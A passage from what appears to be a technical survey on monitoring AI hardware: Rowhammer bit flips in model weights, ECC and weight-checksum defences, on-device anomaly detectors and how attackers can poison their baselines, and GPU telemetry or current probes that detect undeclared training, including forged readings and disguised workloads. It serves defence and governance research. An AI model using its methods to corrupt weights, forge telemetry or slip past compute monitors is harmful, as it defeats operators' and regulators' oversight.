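An attacker who can flip bits in the weights might try to flip them in the monitor too. The researchers argue that the two use different kinds of memory. The weights are so large that they have to be stored in DRAM, the dense memory that Rowhammer attacks. The monitor needs only a few kilobytes, which fit in SRAM and registers on the chip itself. Rowhammer doesn't affect SRAM and registers, which use a different kind of cell, and ordinary software can't address them.

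Because the monitor is small, protecting it also takes little extra hardware. A standard error-correcting code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, or 512 bytes for a 4-kilobyte memory. The chip could also hold three copies of the small neural network and take a majority vote. This would add 0.086 square millimetres, which the researchers consider negligible, but on the AlexNet chip it would raise the monitor's share of the area from 3.5% to 7.3%.

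The estimate of a few kilobytes may also be too low. Cosine drift is measured against a clean pattern, and ResNet-18's first layer produces about 800,000 activations for a standard image. At one byte each, the pattern for that layer alone would take up about 800 kilobytes. The design would have to condense it, perhaps to one average per channel, or keep it in the DRAM that Rowhammer can reach.

To protect privacy, the monitor sends only its verdict and, if required, the number of the damaged layer. Only trusted firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip, can change the monitor's settings.

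The protection fails if an attacker compromises that firmware, because the attacker could then change the thresholds or switch off the counters. Malicious circuitry added during design or manufacture could bypass the monitor, and someone with the right equipment could open the chip and probe it directly. *BARE-AI* acknowledges these three weaknesses. It also lists attacks that disturb the voltage or clock among the ways to corrupt weights, but such attacks could also disrupt a monitor on the same chip, possibly all three copies at once.

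### Error-correcting memory and Rowhammer on GPUs

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits alongside the data. On the NVIDIA workstation cards that researchers have attacked with Rowhammer, one check byte appears to protect each 16 bytes of data. The memory can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip of a different bit, in which case the hardware changes the wrong bit and reports a successful correction.

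When *GPUHammer* appeared in July 2025, ECC was a good defense. The attack had produced only eight bit flips in an RTX A6000, and ECC could correct all of them. But ECC slowed AI programs by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory, so many systems leave it off by default.

By 2026 this defence was weaker. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced far more bit flips on four NVIDIA workstation cards. The table shows their results with ECC off, after they attacked four sections of memory on each card for a day apiece.

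| Card | Flipped bits | Pairs within 16 bytes | Triples within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 |

They then turned ECC on for the A6000. Across four sections of memory, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, or about one an hour. The card silently miscorrected one more. Each detected error stopped every program on the GPU until somebody reset the card. Lin and colleagues also showed that an ordinary user could exploit these errors to take control of the host computer.

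ECC is still valuable for protecting weights, though. An attack like the 13-flip one on ResNet-18 has to change particular bits, and ECC would correct each of those flips unless at least two more occurred in the same 16 bytes. On this evidence, an attacker is much more likely to crash the GPU than to alter a chosen weight unnoticed.

*BARE-AI* is therefore too dismissive when it calls ECC "ineffective against adversarially targeted flips". It argues that the number of check bits grows roughly as t × log₂ n, where n is the block size in bits and t is the number of flips the code can correct, while the overhead of its own method stays the same however many bits an attacker flips. For the GPU's 16-byte blocks, correcting one flip takes about 8 check bits, or 6.25% of the data, and correcting two takes about 16. But t counts flips within one block, so a code that corrects one flip per block can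 repair 100 flips in 100 different blocks and restore the exact weights.

ECC also provides a ready-made local detector, because the GPU counts the errors it corrects. A sudden rise in that count may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and that a silent miscorrection looks like an ordinary correction.

The known attacks do not work on every GPU. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on any of the newer-generation cards they tested, including the L40, which is closely related to the L40S that Benda and colleagues used in their experiment. *GPUHammer* found none on the A100, a data-centre GPU. A different attack pattern might still work on these cards.

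NVIDIA now recommends that operators turn on ECC, watch its error counts, and use the IOMMU to restrict the GPU's access to the computer's memory, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources among researchers. Restricting access this way may conflict with NVIDIA's own Argus monitor, which requires IOMMU passthrough. Some customers also can't turn on ECC, including Lin and colleagues, who rented three of the cards from a cloud provider that didn't allow it.

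### Checking the weights directly

A checksum is a short number calculated from a block of data. If the weights change, the checksum usually changes too, whatever the model is processing. An unfamiliar image therefore cannot cause a false alarm, though it might with BARE-AI. The disadvantage, as Sateesan and Dushku pointed out, is that harmless bit flips also trigger an alarm.

*RADAR* (2021) stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights in secure memory and recalculates it while the model runs. In simulation this added less than 1% to inference time. Two bits allow only four values, so an arbitrary change would have roughly a one-in-four chance of going unnoticed. RADAR compensates with a checksum designed around the bits that gradient attacks usually target, so it protects less well against attackers who target other bits.

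A cryptographic hash is a much longer checksum that an attacker can't realistically forge, but it is slow to compute. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) estimates that hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. That delay may be acceptable when a server loads the model, but a bit that flips afterwards would go unnoticed until the next check.

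*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks the weights every time they enter the chip. It stores a 36-bit check in the lowest bits of each block of weights and adjusts other weights to limit the loss of quality. The check depends on a secret key, so a change made without the key has about a one-in-69-billion chance of passing. The chip can start calculating before it has verified a whole segment, but it holds back the results until a 128-bit check succeeds.

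The longer checks add 0.2% to the size of the weights. In simulations with a small language model, SILK increased the time to read the weights by 0.41%, compared with 1.95% for a similar design that stores all its checks separately. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose by less than 0.4% on average. SILK's design assumes the chip can be trusted and excludes physical attacks, much as BARE-AI's does. But SILK needs new hardware, and it can detect altered weights but not repair them, so the device would have to reload a clean copy.

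LM-Fix, by contrast, works on existing GPUs. After each response, it gives the language model a fixed test input and compares the result with a stored reference. With a test of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), it caught 91–99.8% of single random bit flips in ten models and added 1–7.7% to the running time. The flips it missed were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. It also caught every attack in tests of two published methods for removing safety training.

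On Llama-3.2-1B, LM-Fix caught 96.6% of single flips, whereas BARE-AI's detection accuracy was 82% even with 100 flips. The measures differ, but LM-Fix has the advantage of using a fixed input. That input has only one correct result, so any difference indicates a fault, while BARE-AI has to allow for normal variation between inputs.

LM-Fix is also better at repair. It stores extra data equal to 1.9–5% of the model's size, which lets it recover the exact original values of up to 50 altered weights per layer. BARE-AI stores only two numbers per layer, but its repair leaves language models close to useless. However, LM-Fix runs as ordinary software, so an intruder who controls the system could fake the comparison. It also requires identical rounding every time, so a software update that changed the rounding would require a new reference.

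Protecting only a language model's weights leaves its KV cache exposed. The cache holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and a server may share them between users whose prompts begin the same way. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that one corrupted block can affect every later request that uses it. It proposes storing a hash with each block, checking it before every reuse, and recalculating the block from the weights if it no longer matches its hash. SILK protects the cache as well as the weights. BARE-AI might detect the resulting change in activations, but its tests covered only altered weights.

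## Detectors that learn what is normal on the device itself

TERMon and BARE-AI both depend on training done before the device goes into use. The resulting baseline works only if the device in the field behaves like the one in the laboratory, and physical readings often differ. A board in a sealed case runs hotter than an identical board beside a fan, and the same chip draws more power for one AI model than for another. A baseline may not carry over at all to a different GPU model.

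Normal behaviour also drifts. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (Weatherly and Lin, 2026) lists some causes in factories: lighting and humidity change, tools wear out and batches of material vary. The equivalents for a chip would be a dusty heatsink, a hot summer or a new driver.

Ren, Köhle and colleagues (2025), in *On-Device Continual Learning for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Manufacturing*, measured how badly an outdated baseline can perform. Their camera inspects a holder whose five positions take parts of five shapes, in more than 50,000 arrangements. A detector that had learned 117 arrangements had an AUROC of 0.535 on 35 new ones. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random faulty item as more unusual than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Retraining in the cloud would help, but factories often have limited bandwidth,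 private data and rules against outside connections.

Most experiments with on-device training monitor appliances, machines or products, not AI workloads. Their methods and resource requirements should carry over fairly well, because the detector receives a short list of numbers in either case, but their error rates don't, because a broken fridge and a compromised GPU produce very different readings.

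### A running mean and deviation

The cheapest baseline consists of a mean and a standard deviation for each feature. A device can update both without storing old readings. When reading number k arrives, the standard method is

μₖ = μₖ₋₁ + (xₖ − μₖ₋₁) / k

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + (xₖ − μₖ₋₁)(xₖ − μₖ)

Here μ is the mean, S is the sum of squared deviations, and the standard deviation σ is √(Sₖ/k). If the first 99 readings average 0.87 amps and the hundredth is 0.97, the mean rises by a hundredth of the difference, to 0.871. The device then computes each new reading's z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies from the mean.

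Albaiz and Amsaad (2026), in *Fully Autonomous Z-Score—Based TinyML Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained MCUs*, put such a detector on a cheap microcontroller to monitor a mini-fridge for 14 days. The board condensed 1,000 samples of the fridge's current into one reading every 30 seconds. The detector used five features: the current, its recent average, its recent variation, its slope and how long the compressor had been running. It learned a baseline during an initial training period and then kept it fixed. It raised an alarm when the average absolute value of the five z-scores exceeded 2.5. A separate rule raised an alarm if the compressor stayed off for about an hour.

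The whole program used 3.3 KB of working memory and 63 KB of permanent storage. Most of the working memory probably held the 1,000 raw samples, because the baseline is only ten numbers, or 40 bytes. Each decision took 20–40 microseconds, though speed hardly matters when readings arrive every 30 seconds.

Each decision also uses very little energy. *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (2026), which trains its detector off the board, estimates the energy of a decision by multiplying its running time by the microcontroller's rated power, about 75 milliwatts (22.6 milliamps at 3.3 volts). At that power, a 40-microsecond decision on a similar chip would take about 3 microjoules. Keeping the chip awake for a day would take about 6,400 joules, so nearly all the energy would go to waiting and sampling.

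The detector caught every fault the researchers induced and raised no false alarms, but the faults were few and mostly obvious. One kept the compressor running for about five hours, and the one-hour rule, not the z-scores, caught the power cuts. Albaiz and Amsaad call the result a proof of concept.

Averaging the z-scores can also hide a fault that affects only one feature, as the combined score did in the TERMon tests. If the other four features are normal and follow bell curves, their absolute z-scores average about 0.8. The fifth then has to reach about 9.3 before the average of all five exceeds 2.5.

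A baseline of this kind would take 160 bytes for the 20 GPU readings that Benda and colleagues collected. If the running time grows in proportion to the number of features, scoring the readings ten times a second would use less than 0.2% of the microcontroller's time.

### Clusters for several normal states

A single mean suits a machine with one normal state, but a GPU has several. Benda and colleagues' card drew 44.6 watts when idle and 348.9 watts in training. If it spent half its time in each state, its mean would be about 197 watts and its standard deviation about 152. The Rowhammer program, at 237 watts, would have a z-score of only 0.26 and look normal. A detector that stored the two states separately could notice the program, because its power draw is 112 watts from the nearest normal state.

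K-means clustering finds such states automatically. It starts with k guesses for their centres, assigns each reading to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its readings, and repeats. The anomaly score is the distance from a new reading to the nearest centre.

Albaiz and Amsaad (2026), in *K-Means Based TinyML Anomaly Detection and Distributed Model Reuse*, ran this method on the same kind of board, again with 14 days of data from a mini-fridge. They used three clusters, one for each state of the compressor: off, running steadily, or starting up and working hard. The board trained on the first fifth of the records, about 8,600 of 43,285, in 59.3 seconds, which at 75 milliwatts uses about 4.4 joules.

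Scoring all the records with clustering took 58.5 seconds, or 1.4 milliseconds per record, almost exactly as long as with the z-score method. A z-score takes at most 40 microseconds to calculate, so most of the time probably goes on reading records from the memory card and preparing them. Clustering therefore adds almost no time to detection.

The detector found all the injected faults, but the paper describes its false positives only as "low". The threshold starts at the 95th percentile of the training distances, which flags 5% of the training readings, or about 150 a day at this sampling rate. An adjustable factor can raise the threshold, and the published value of 9.0 suggests a large factor, because readings with five features on this scale typically lie only about 2.2 from their overall average.

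After training, the board wrote the centres, scaling figures and threshold to a text file on the memory card. A second, identical board loaded the file, skipped the training and flagged exactly the same anomalies. All the data came from one fridge, so the test shows that the file transfers correctly but not that one fridge's baseline suits another. The second board checks only that the file has the right number of values, all within plausible ranges, so an attacker who raised the threshold in a shared file could stop every device that loaded it from detecting anomalies.

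### Updating what a neural network remembers

Sound and images contain too many numbers to compare directly, so detectors usually pass them through a neural network that extracts features. Retraining the network on a small device takes a lot of memory and computation, because the device has to store intermediate results and work backwards through the network to adjust its weights. The methods that Weatherly and Lin trained this way went through the data 300 times for each new task. Freezing the network and updating only the stored features that represent normal data takes much less memory and computation.

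Zewail, Ehab and colleagues (2026), in *On-Edge Acoustic Continual Anomaly Detection*, took this approach on two small boards with different microphones. A network trained on another computer turns each second of sound into 32 numbers. It has about 135,000 parameters and takes up less than 140 KB. The baseline is a prototype p, a single point that represents normal sound. Whenever a new reading e lies within a distance of 0.7, the board moves the prototype 10% of the way towards it:

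p ← 0.9p + 0.1e

An alarm requires three readings in a row beyond the threshold.

The researchers played 182 ten-second recordings of toys and factory machines on a laptop placed 30 centimetres from the boards. Half contained faults. Accuracy ranged from 79% to 95%, depending on the board and the machine. The two boards caught 89% and 91% of the faults overall, and each wrongly flagged 12 of the 91 normal recordings, or 13%. At that rate, a board that judged ten seconds of sound at a time would raise about 1,100 false alarms a day.

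Zewail and colleagues don't compare these results with a version that never updates its prototype, so the study shows that the boards can keep learning but not that this improves detection. The system also stores raw spectrograms, which record the frequencies in the sound, in a cloud database, so not all the data stays local.

A single prototype can't represent a product with many normal appearances. Ren and colleagues instead keep a memory bank of features from many image patches. For each new normal image, their method adds the features that are farthest from anything already in the bank:

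d(p, M) = min ‖p − m‖²

Here p is a feature from the new image and m is one of the features in the bank M. According to the paper's text, this reduced training memory from about 221 MB to 23 MB, although its table gives the first figure as 227.1 MB. Training on the processor of a Jetson Orin Nano took 0.45 seconds per pass instead of 5.08.

Most of the memory saving comes from processing one image at a time instead of ten. An older method of choosing features needed only 24.1 MB when it also processed one image at a time. Inference was also 11 times faster, taking 0.57 seconds instead of 6.34. This may have the same cause, since the way a detector learned its baseline shouldn't make that much difference to its speed.

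The improvement in detection is more convincing. Learning from one normal image of each new arrangement raised the AUROC from 0.535 to 0.890, compared with 0.776 for the older selection method and 0.912 for training on all the images together. Adding sharpened and blurred copies raised it to 0.992. But the test included only 35 normal images, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 8%.

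### Continual learning against simpler methods

The goal of continual learning is to add new knowledge without losing the old. Weatherly and Lin tested DNE, IUF and UCAD, three published methods for continual anomaly detection. They compared these with two ordinary detectors, PatchCore and EfficientAD, which replayed 100 stored images from earlier tasks whenever they learned a new one. They also tested their own method, DINOSaur, which stores features from a frozen network in a separate memory bank for each task.

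One test introduced 15 types of product one after another. Others simulated drift by changing the colour, sharpness or geometry of tile photographs in ten steps. The table shows the AUROC after the last step and the time per image on a Jetson Orin Nano.

| Method | Network | 15 products | Colour drift | Blur drift | Geometric drift | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | retrained | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 61 |
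| IUF | retrained | 0.508 | 0.521 | 0.516 | 0.525 | out of memory |
| UCAD | frozen | 0.798 | 0.566 | 0.582 | 0.480 | 957 |
| EfficientAD with replay | partly frozen | 0.529 | 0.565 | 0.566 | 0.510 | 35 |
| PatchCore with replay | frozen | 0.925 | 0.836 | 0.832 | 0.509 | 119 |
| DINOSaur | frozen | 0.968 | 0.928 | 0.891 | 0.519 | 92 |

None of the three specialised methods performed nearly as well as PatchCore. Replay alone can't explain the gap, because EfficientAD also used it and did little better than guessing. Freezing the network and storing its features seems to matter more. This also takes less computation, which suits small devices. DINOSaur can learn a new task on the Jetson in under 30 seconds.

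The comparison may underrate the methods that did badly. All of them learned from normal images alone, whereas some earlier evaluations of DNE and IUF also used artificial faults. Weatherly and Lin used one learning rate for every method, which may have suited some better than others. DINOSaur's lead over PatchCore may be partly due to its newer network.

A detector with a high AUROC can also have a badly chosen threshold. In the test with 15 products, DNE labelled every image normal and was right 27.7% of the time, so about that share of the images must have been normal. DINOSaur caught 99.1% of the faults but had an overall accuracy of 82.9%, which implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 60% of the normal images.

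No method handled geometric drift, which rotates, shifts and distorts the image. The closest equivalent on a GPU might be a driver update that changes how the GPU's readings relate to one another. The device would then probably need a completely new baseline. The benchmark also signals the start of each new task, while real drift comes without warning.

### How an attacker can move the baseline

If a detector keeps learning, an attacker can gradually change what it accepts as normal. Suppose an attacker plays sounds to one of the acoustic boards that fall just inside its threshold of 0.7, all displaced in the same direction. Each sound moves the prototype by 0.07, so the next can lie 0.07 farther out and still pass. After ten readings, the prototype has moved by a full threshold width, and the board accepts sounds up to 1.4 from where the prototype began. At one reading a second, this takes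 ten seconds and raises no alarm. The attacker would still have to find sounds that produce the right 32 numbers, which may be difficult.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the general case. If each reading moves the baseline 1/n of the way towards itself, i malicious readings can shift it by

D = i / n

threshold widths. If the detector instead averages everything it has ever seen, starting with n clean readings, each new reading counts for less and the shift is at most

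D = ln(1 + i/n)

With n = 1,000, an attacker needs 3,000 readings to cause a shift of three threshold widths in the first case and at least 19,000 in the second. But an average that gives new readings less and less weight also becomes very slow to follow real changes.

Kloft and Laskov confirmed the danger with real web traffic. They trained a detector on 250 harmless requests and tried to make it accept 20 kinds of attack. No attack needed more than about 88 malicious requests, even though the way the detector replaced old data might have been expected to slow the attacker.

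An attacker who controls only some of the readings can shift the detector's model of normal by only a limited amount. If a share ν of the readings is malicious and the detector keeps accepting the honest ones, the expected shift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) threshold widths, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the readings, the limit is about 0.05 widths, and an attacker would need half of the readings to reach a full width. This limit protects a web server with many visitors much better than a GPU, where an attacker who runs the workload may control nearly every reading.

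Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison an autoencoder that retrained itself on new sensor data that had caused no alert. Their attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify sensor readings gradually, but the detector withstood all ten relevant attacks in a dataset from a water-treatment plant. An autoencoder learns how readings vary together, so a false value from one sensor may conflict with the others. Poisoning might be easier on a GPU, because someone who controls its workload can change its power, temperature and clock speed together.

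### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a fixed reference, as in the fridge detector that used z-scores. An attacker can't shift this reference with new readings, but it also doesn't adapt to legitimate changes, so a clogged fan or a new driver could cause false alarms until somebody records a new baseline.

Slower learning delays an attack, but it delays the detector's adjustment to real changes by the same factor. To stretch the ten-second attack to a week, each reading would have to move the prototype by only 1/604,800 of the distance between them. The detector would then also need a week to complete 63% of its adjustment to a real change.

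Updating the baseline only from accepted readings doesn't solve the problem. If a new cooler suddenly puts every normal reading beyond the threshold, the baseline never adapts. A patient attacker can keep readings within the threshold while gradually shifting the baseline, and the threshold with it.

Capping total drift is a useful compromise. The device keeps its original baseline and prevents the current one from moving more than a distance R from it. If the detection threshold is r, any reading more than R + r from the original baseline counts as abnormal. With R set to half of r, an attacker can extend the accepted range by at most 50%. If legitimate drift exceeds R, a person must approve a new baseline.

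Kloft and Laskov also consider a detector that returns to a saved baseline and temporarily stops learning when false alarms become too frequent. A poisoned baseline tends to cause false alarms because normal readings start to fall outside it. But the device needs a way to tell whether alarms are false, and a legitimate change could trigger the same response.

*Online AutoML* (2026) warns against treating drift as proof of poisoning. In that paper, a drift detector's alarms showed no clear overlap with the training examples that an attacker had mislabelled.

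These safeguards also depend on a clean commissioning period, in which the device learns its first baseline. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added attack data equal to 1–10% of the original records to a water-treatment plant's supposedly normal training data. Of the eleven detectors tested, those based on distance or local density degraded most. Others degraded less, including one that uses a simple histogram for each feature and should run on small devices. The researchers set the thresholds with clean, labelled data, which a device in the field would rarely have, so detectors there could degrade more.

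Clean commissioning requires somebody to control the workload while the device learns, and to do so again after major changes. The acoustic boards need it after every restart, because they store the prototype in memory that loses its contents without power. They are also unusually easy to poison while they relearn. They build the first prototype from 30 readings, but each new reading counts for half of the result, so the last five readings make up 97% of the prototype. An attacker who can cut the power therefore needs to control the sound for only about five seconds.

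Removing bad data later is also hard. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most standard defences are designed for cases where only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned, whereas in continual learning an attacker may control everything the device learns during one task. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses a defence that makes checks from one task to the next, and shows that learning can still settle on a good result if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks.

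A digital signature would stop an attacker from replacing the baseline file that the fridge monitors share. The device would also need a version counter, or an attacker could restore an old file with a valid signature. If only the owner can sign updates, the device can't update its baseline without the owner's permission. If the device signs its own updates, it will also sign a baseline that it has learned from poisoned readings.

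### Traces of poisoned training data

Poisoning can also target the AI workload itself, when a device trains a model on bad data. In *Edge Intelligence on Command*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, Kuchida (2025) tested whether this changes the device's telemetry. He trained a traffic-sign classifier on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, and recorded its heat with a thermal camera. In separate runs, he mislabelled 5–20% of the images or covered part of each with a black patch.

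Temperature and training time rose with the share of bad images. When 20% of the images had patches, the Pi was 5.3 °C hotter on average than in clean training. Poisoned runs took 18–22% longer and used more of the processor. Kuchida attributes this to slower learning, because bad examples push the model's weights in conflicting directions. Some of the extra heat may come from the longer runs, which give the board more time to warm up.

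Kuchida then connected ten Pis that trained a shared model to recognise types of rubbish, some by federated learning and some by splitting the model between the Pis and a server. He poisoned the data on one, four, seven or all ten of them. Software on each Pi recorded processor use, memory, disk activity and temperature, and an algorithm counted how often the readings changed abruptly. Kuchida compared these counts with those from an idle device and from training on clean data.

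The better of two classifiers, using only the resulting index, recognised poisoned rounds with 77% accuracy in federated learning and 81% in split learning. Adding the raw count and the shared model's accuracy and loss raised the federated result to 87%. If the four set-ups contributed equally, a classifier that labelled every round poisoned would score 55%, the share of rounds that came from poisoned devices. The results may also be too high, because rounds from the same session would have appeared in both the training and test data if Kuchida split the rounds at random.

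The signs were also inconsistent. In one trial with blurred images on seven devices, the average index was no higher for the poisoned devices than for the clean ones, although it varied more. Training on the single Pi took longer with poisoned data, but heavily poisoned federated training stopped after about 7 rounds because the model had stopped improving, compared with up to 40 rounds for clean training.

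The method still worked with up to 12 extra programs running in the background, though less consistently for wrong labels. But a thermostat kept the test room at about 23 °C, whereas a device outdoors could easily warm up by 5 °C on a sunny afternoon. Kuchida expects more false alarms on phones, which do many things at once. He also assumes that the attacker can alter the training images but not the telemetry, so the results don't apply to an intruder who controls the whole device.

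This method probably would not reveal poisoning of one of the simple detectors either. The Pi's behaviour changed because bad data affected how training progressed. Updating a running mean or a prototype takes the same few calculations whether the reading is genuine or malicious, so the poisoning should not affect temperature or processor use.

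## Reading a GPU's own sensors or measuring it from outside

Kuchida's results apply only if the attacker does not tamper with the device's telemetry. A sensor outside the device avoids that assumption but offers fewer kinds of reading. Two 2026 studies, both much larger than the L40S experiment, allow a comparison of the two approaches. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the GPU's own NVML readings, while Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables. Both studies tried to recognise training without seeing the model or its data. They used classifiers that learned from labelled examples of each kind of work, rather than anomaly detectors.

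### Why training leaves a trace

During inference, a model processes its input in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An optimizer then updates the weights. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it.

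They treat this as a physical limit that no operator can avoid, but a monitor measures watts, not how much text the GPU has processed. A server that answers three times as many requests could use as much energy as a training run. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 inference set-ups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. A monitor therefore also has to track how the readings change over time.

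The optimizer update is the most recognisable change. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this step, so the GPU draws less current than in the other two. Almost all of the signal's power lay below 20 kHz, and the steps differed most clearly below 200 Hz.

### Features and results

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 9 NVML readings | Current in the power cables |
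| Samples per second | 1 | About 10 million |
| GPUs | 9 models, from a laptop card to the B200 | One H200 |
| Recordings | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 930 five-second traces, about 1.3 hours |
| Features | 166 | 30 |
| Question | Training or not? | Training, inference or non-AI work? |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |

The nine NVML readings are power, temperature, memory in use, two utilization figures, two clock speeds and PCIe traffic in each direction. Rahman and Tajdari calculated 13 statistics for each, such as the mean and the range, which gives 117 of the 166 features. Most of the others describe patterns over time, such as how closely the power readings match those from a few seconds earlier. A repeated training cycle should produce a close match.

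Both studies used random forests, which combine the votes of several hundred decision trees, each applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. Gargiulo and Kulp used one forest to separate AI from non-AI work and a second to separate training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari recommend the same two steps for practical use. Their second forest leaves out absolute levels of power and memory, which depend heavily on the GPU model.

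The NVML classifier identified 98.9% of the 30-second training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. At that rate, a monitor that checked one GPU every 30 seconds would raise about 88 false alarms a day.

Shortening the windows to five seconds hardly changed the accuracy, which was 98.15%. A five-second window contains only about five readings, too few to compare readings five or more seconds apart, so the classifier probably relied mainly on simple statistics, such as average power and memory use.

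NVML can't show much of what happens within a second. According to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), its power reading is a one-second average. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) cites earlier work which found that NVIDIA's power telemetry sampled only about a quarter of the running time on recent GPUs. If an optimizer update lowered a GPU's power from 400 watts to 200 for 20 milliseconds, a one-second average would fall by only 4 watts, while the current probe would take about 200,000 samples during the dip.

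The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on language models that weren't in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari held back whole runs in their main test, but the training data could have included other runs of the same program. When they held back every run of a program, accuracy on ordinary workloads averaged 97.6%.

The probe study covers a narrower range of workloads. Its inference recordings include prompt processing but not the word-by-word generation of answers, which is a large part of a chatbot's work. Every training recording contains at least one complete optimizer update, which is the clearest sign of training. If a large training run updated its weights every 20 seconds, most five-second windows would miss the update. Both studies also tested disguised workloads, which were harder to detect in some cases.

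### Moving a baseline to another GPU

A single baseline recorded by the manufacturer and shipped with every device may not work across different GPU models. Rahman and Tajdari tested a similar idea by training a classifier on one GPU model and using it on another. Accuracy was consistently above 90% between data-centre GPUs, but often fell below 50% when the classifier moved from a consumer GPU to a data-centre GPU.

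Differences in scale may explain much of this. The laptop card in the study has 6 GB of memory and the H200 has 141 GB, so a job that fills the laptop card's memory would leave the H200's almost empty. A classifier that had learned to associate training with a certain amount of memory use on one card would perform badly on the other.

Training on a variety of GPUs nearly eliminated the problem. A classifier trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth scored 100% in eight of the nine cases. The exception was the B200, for which the paper gives 99.4% in its text and 99.8% in a table.

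These scores are higher than some from classifiers trained and tested on the same GPU model, which scored as low as 95.1% on the laptop card. This is probably because many of the same programs ran on several GPUs, so a classifier moved to a new GPU had already seen many of the test programs in training. The tests on a single GPU model used different programs for training and testing. If a customer ran a new AI model on a new GPU, both the program and the GPU would be new to the classifier.

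A shipped baseline should therefore be built from many GPU models, including models closely related to the one it will monitor. Even 90% accuracy is too low for an alarm, because a detector that judged a GPU every 30 seconds and got one normal judgement in ten wrong would raise 288 false alarms a day. An anomaly detector may also transfer less well to a new GPU model than a classifier, because it may flag a shift in the readings as an anomaly. A classifier still works if the readings for training and inference both shift but stay on the correct sides of its boundary.

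The probe study can't show whether a baseline would work even on a second H200. Its features don't depend on signal strength, which should help, but Gargiulo and Kulp leave tests on other devices to future work.

### Recording the baseline in place

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* avoids the transfer problem by recording the detector's baseline on the same GPU it will monitor. The detector learns only from permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating answers). It uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. An unusual reading has few neighbours, so it takes fewer splits to separate it from the rest.

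On one H200 running a small language model, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also ran continuously over recordings from a separate test day, checking a new window every second and raising an alarm after three flags in five windows. It caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is 2.7 a day, but with only one false alarm to go on, the true rate could plausibly be between one every two weeks and 15 a day.

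An incomplete baseline made the detector useless. When it had learned only from answer generation, its alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, which an operator would soon notice. In another test, the threshold was based partly on recordings of an idle GPU, but the forest hadn't learned from them. Idling looked so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training, so the detector raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes.

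An operator can expose this second failure by running a known training job and checking that the detector flags it. The working detector flagged every window of such a job, and the failed one flagged 0.17% of them. A manufacturer could include a short test like this with each device.

### Forged readings

Whoever controls the host computer can forge NVML readings, so the readings are unreliable when the suspect is the machine's owner or an intruder with full control. A cloud provider can still rely on them to check a customer, because the customer controls only their own programs.

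*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with that level of control can also reset or suppress the GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in log protected against tampering. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if nobody can alter the readings. If someone does alter them, a better classifier wouldn't help, because its input would still be false.

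A cheap meter can expose crude forgeries. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 to a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with NVML's. For ordinary workloads, the relationship was roughly

wall power = 0.97 × NVML power + 76 watts

with a typical error of 38 watts. If malware reported an idle GPU at 22 watts while the GPU was really drawing 300, the plug should show about 367 watts instead of the expected 97. This check covers only one of the nine readings, and it wouldn't expose a replay from another job with the same power draw.

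Monfared and colleagues propose another check that doesn't rely on the GPU's sensors. An outside computer sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which should come late if the GPU is secretly doing other work. However, the puzzles use power and computing time, and a late answer doesn't show what else the GPU was doing. The researchers say the method can provide clues but doesn't prove anything by itself.

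### Protecting an outside probe

A current probe bypasses the driver, so malware can change its readings only by changing what the GPU does. But someone has to install the probe and make sure it stays in place. An operator with access to the machine could move it to another cable or replace its output with a recorded signal. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

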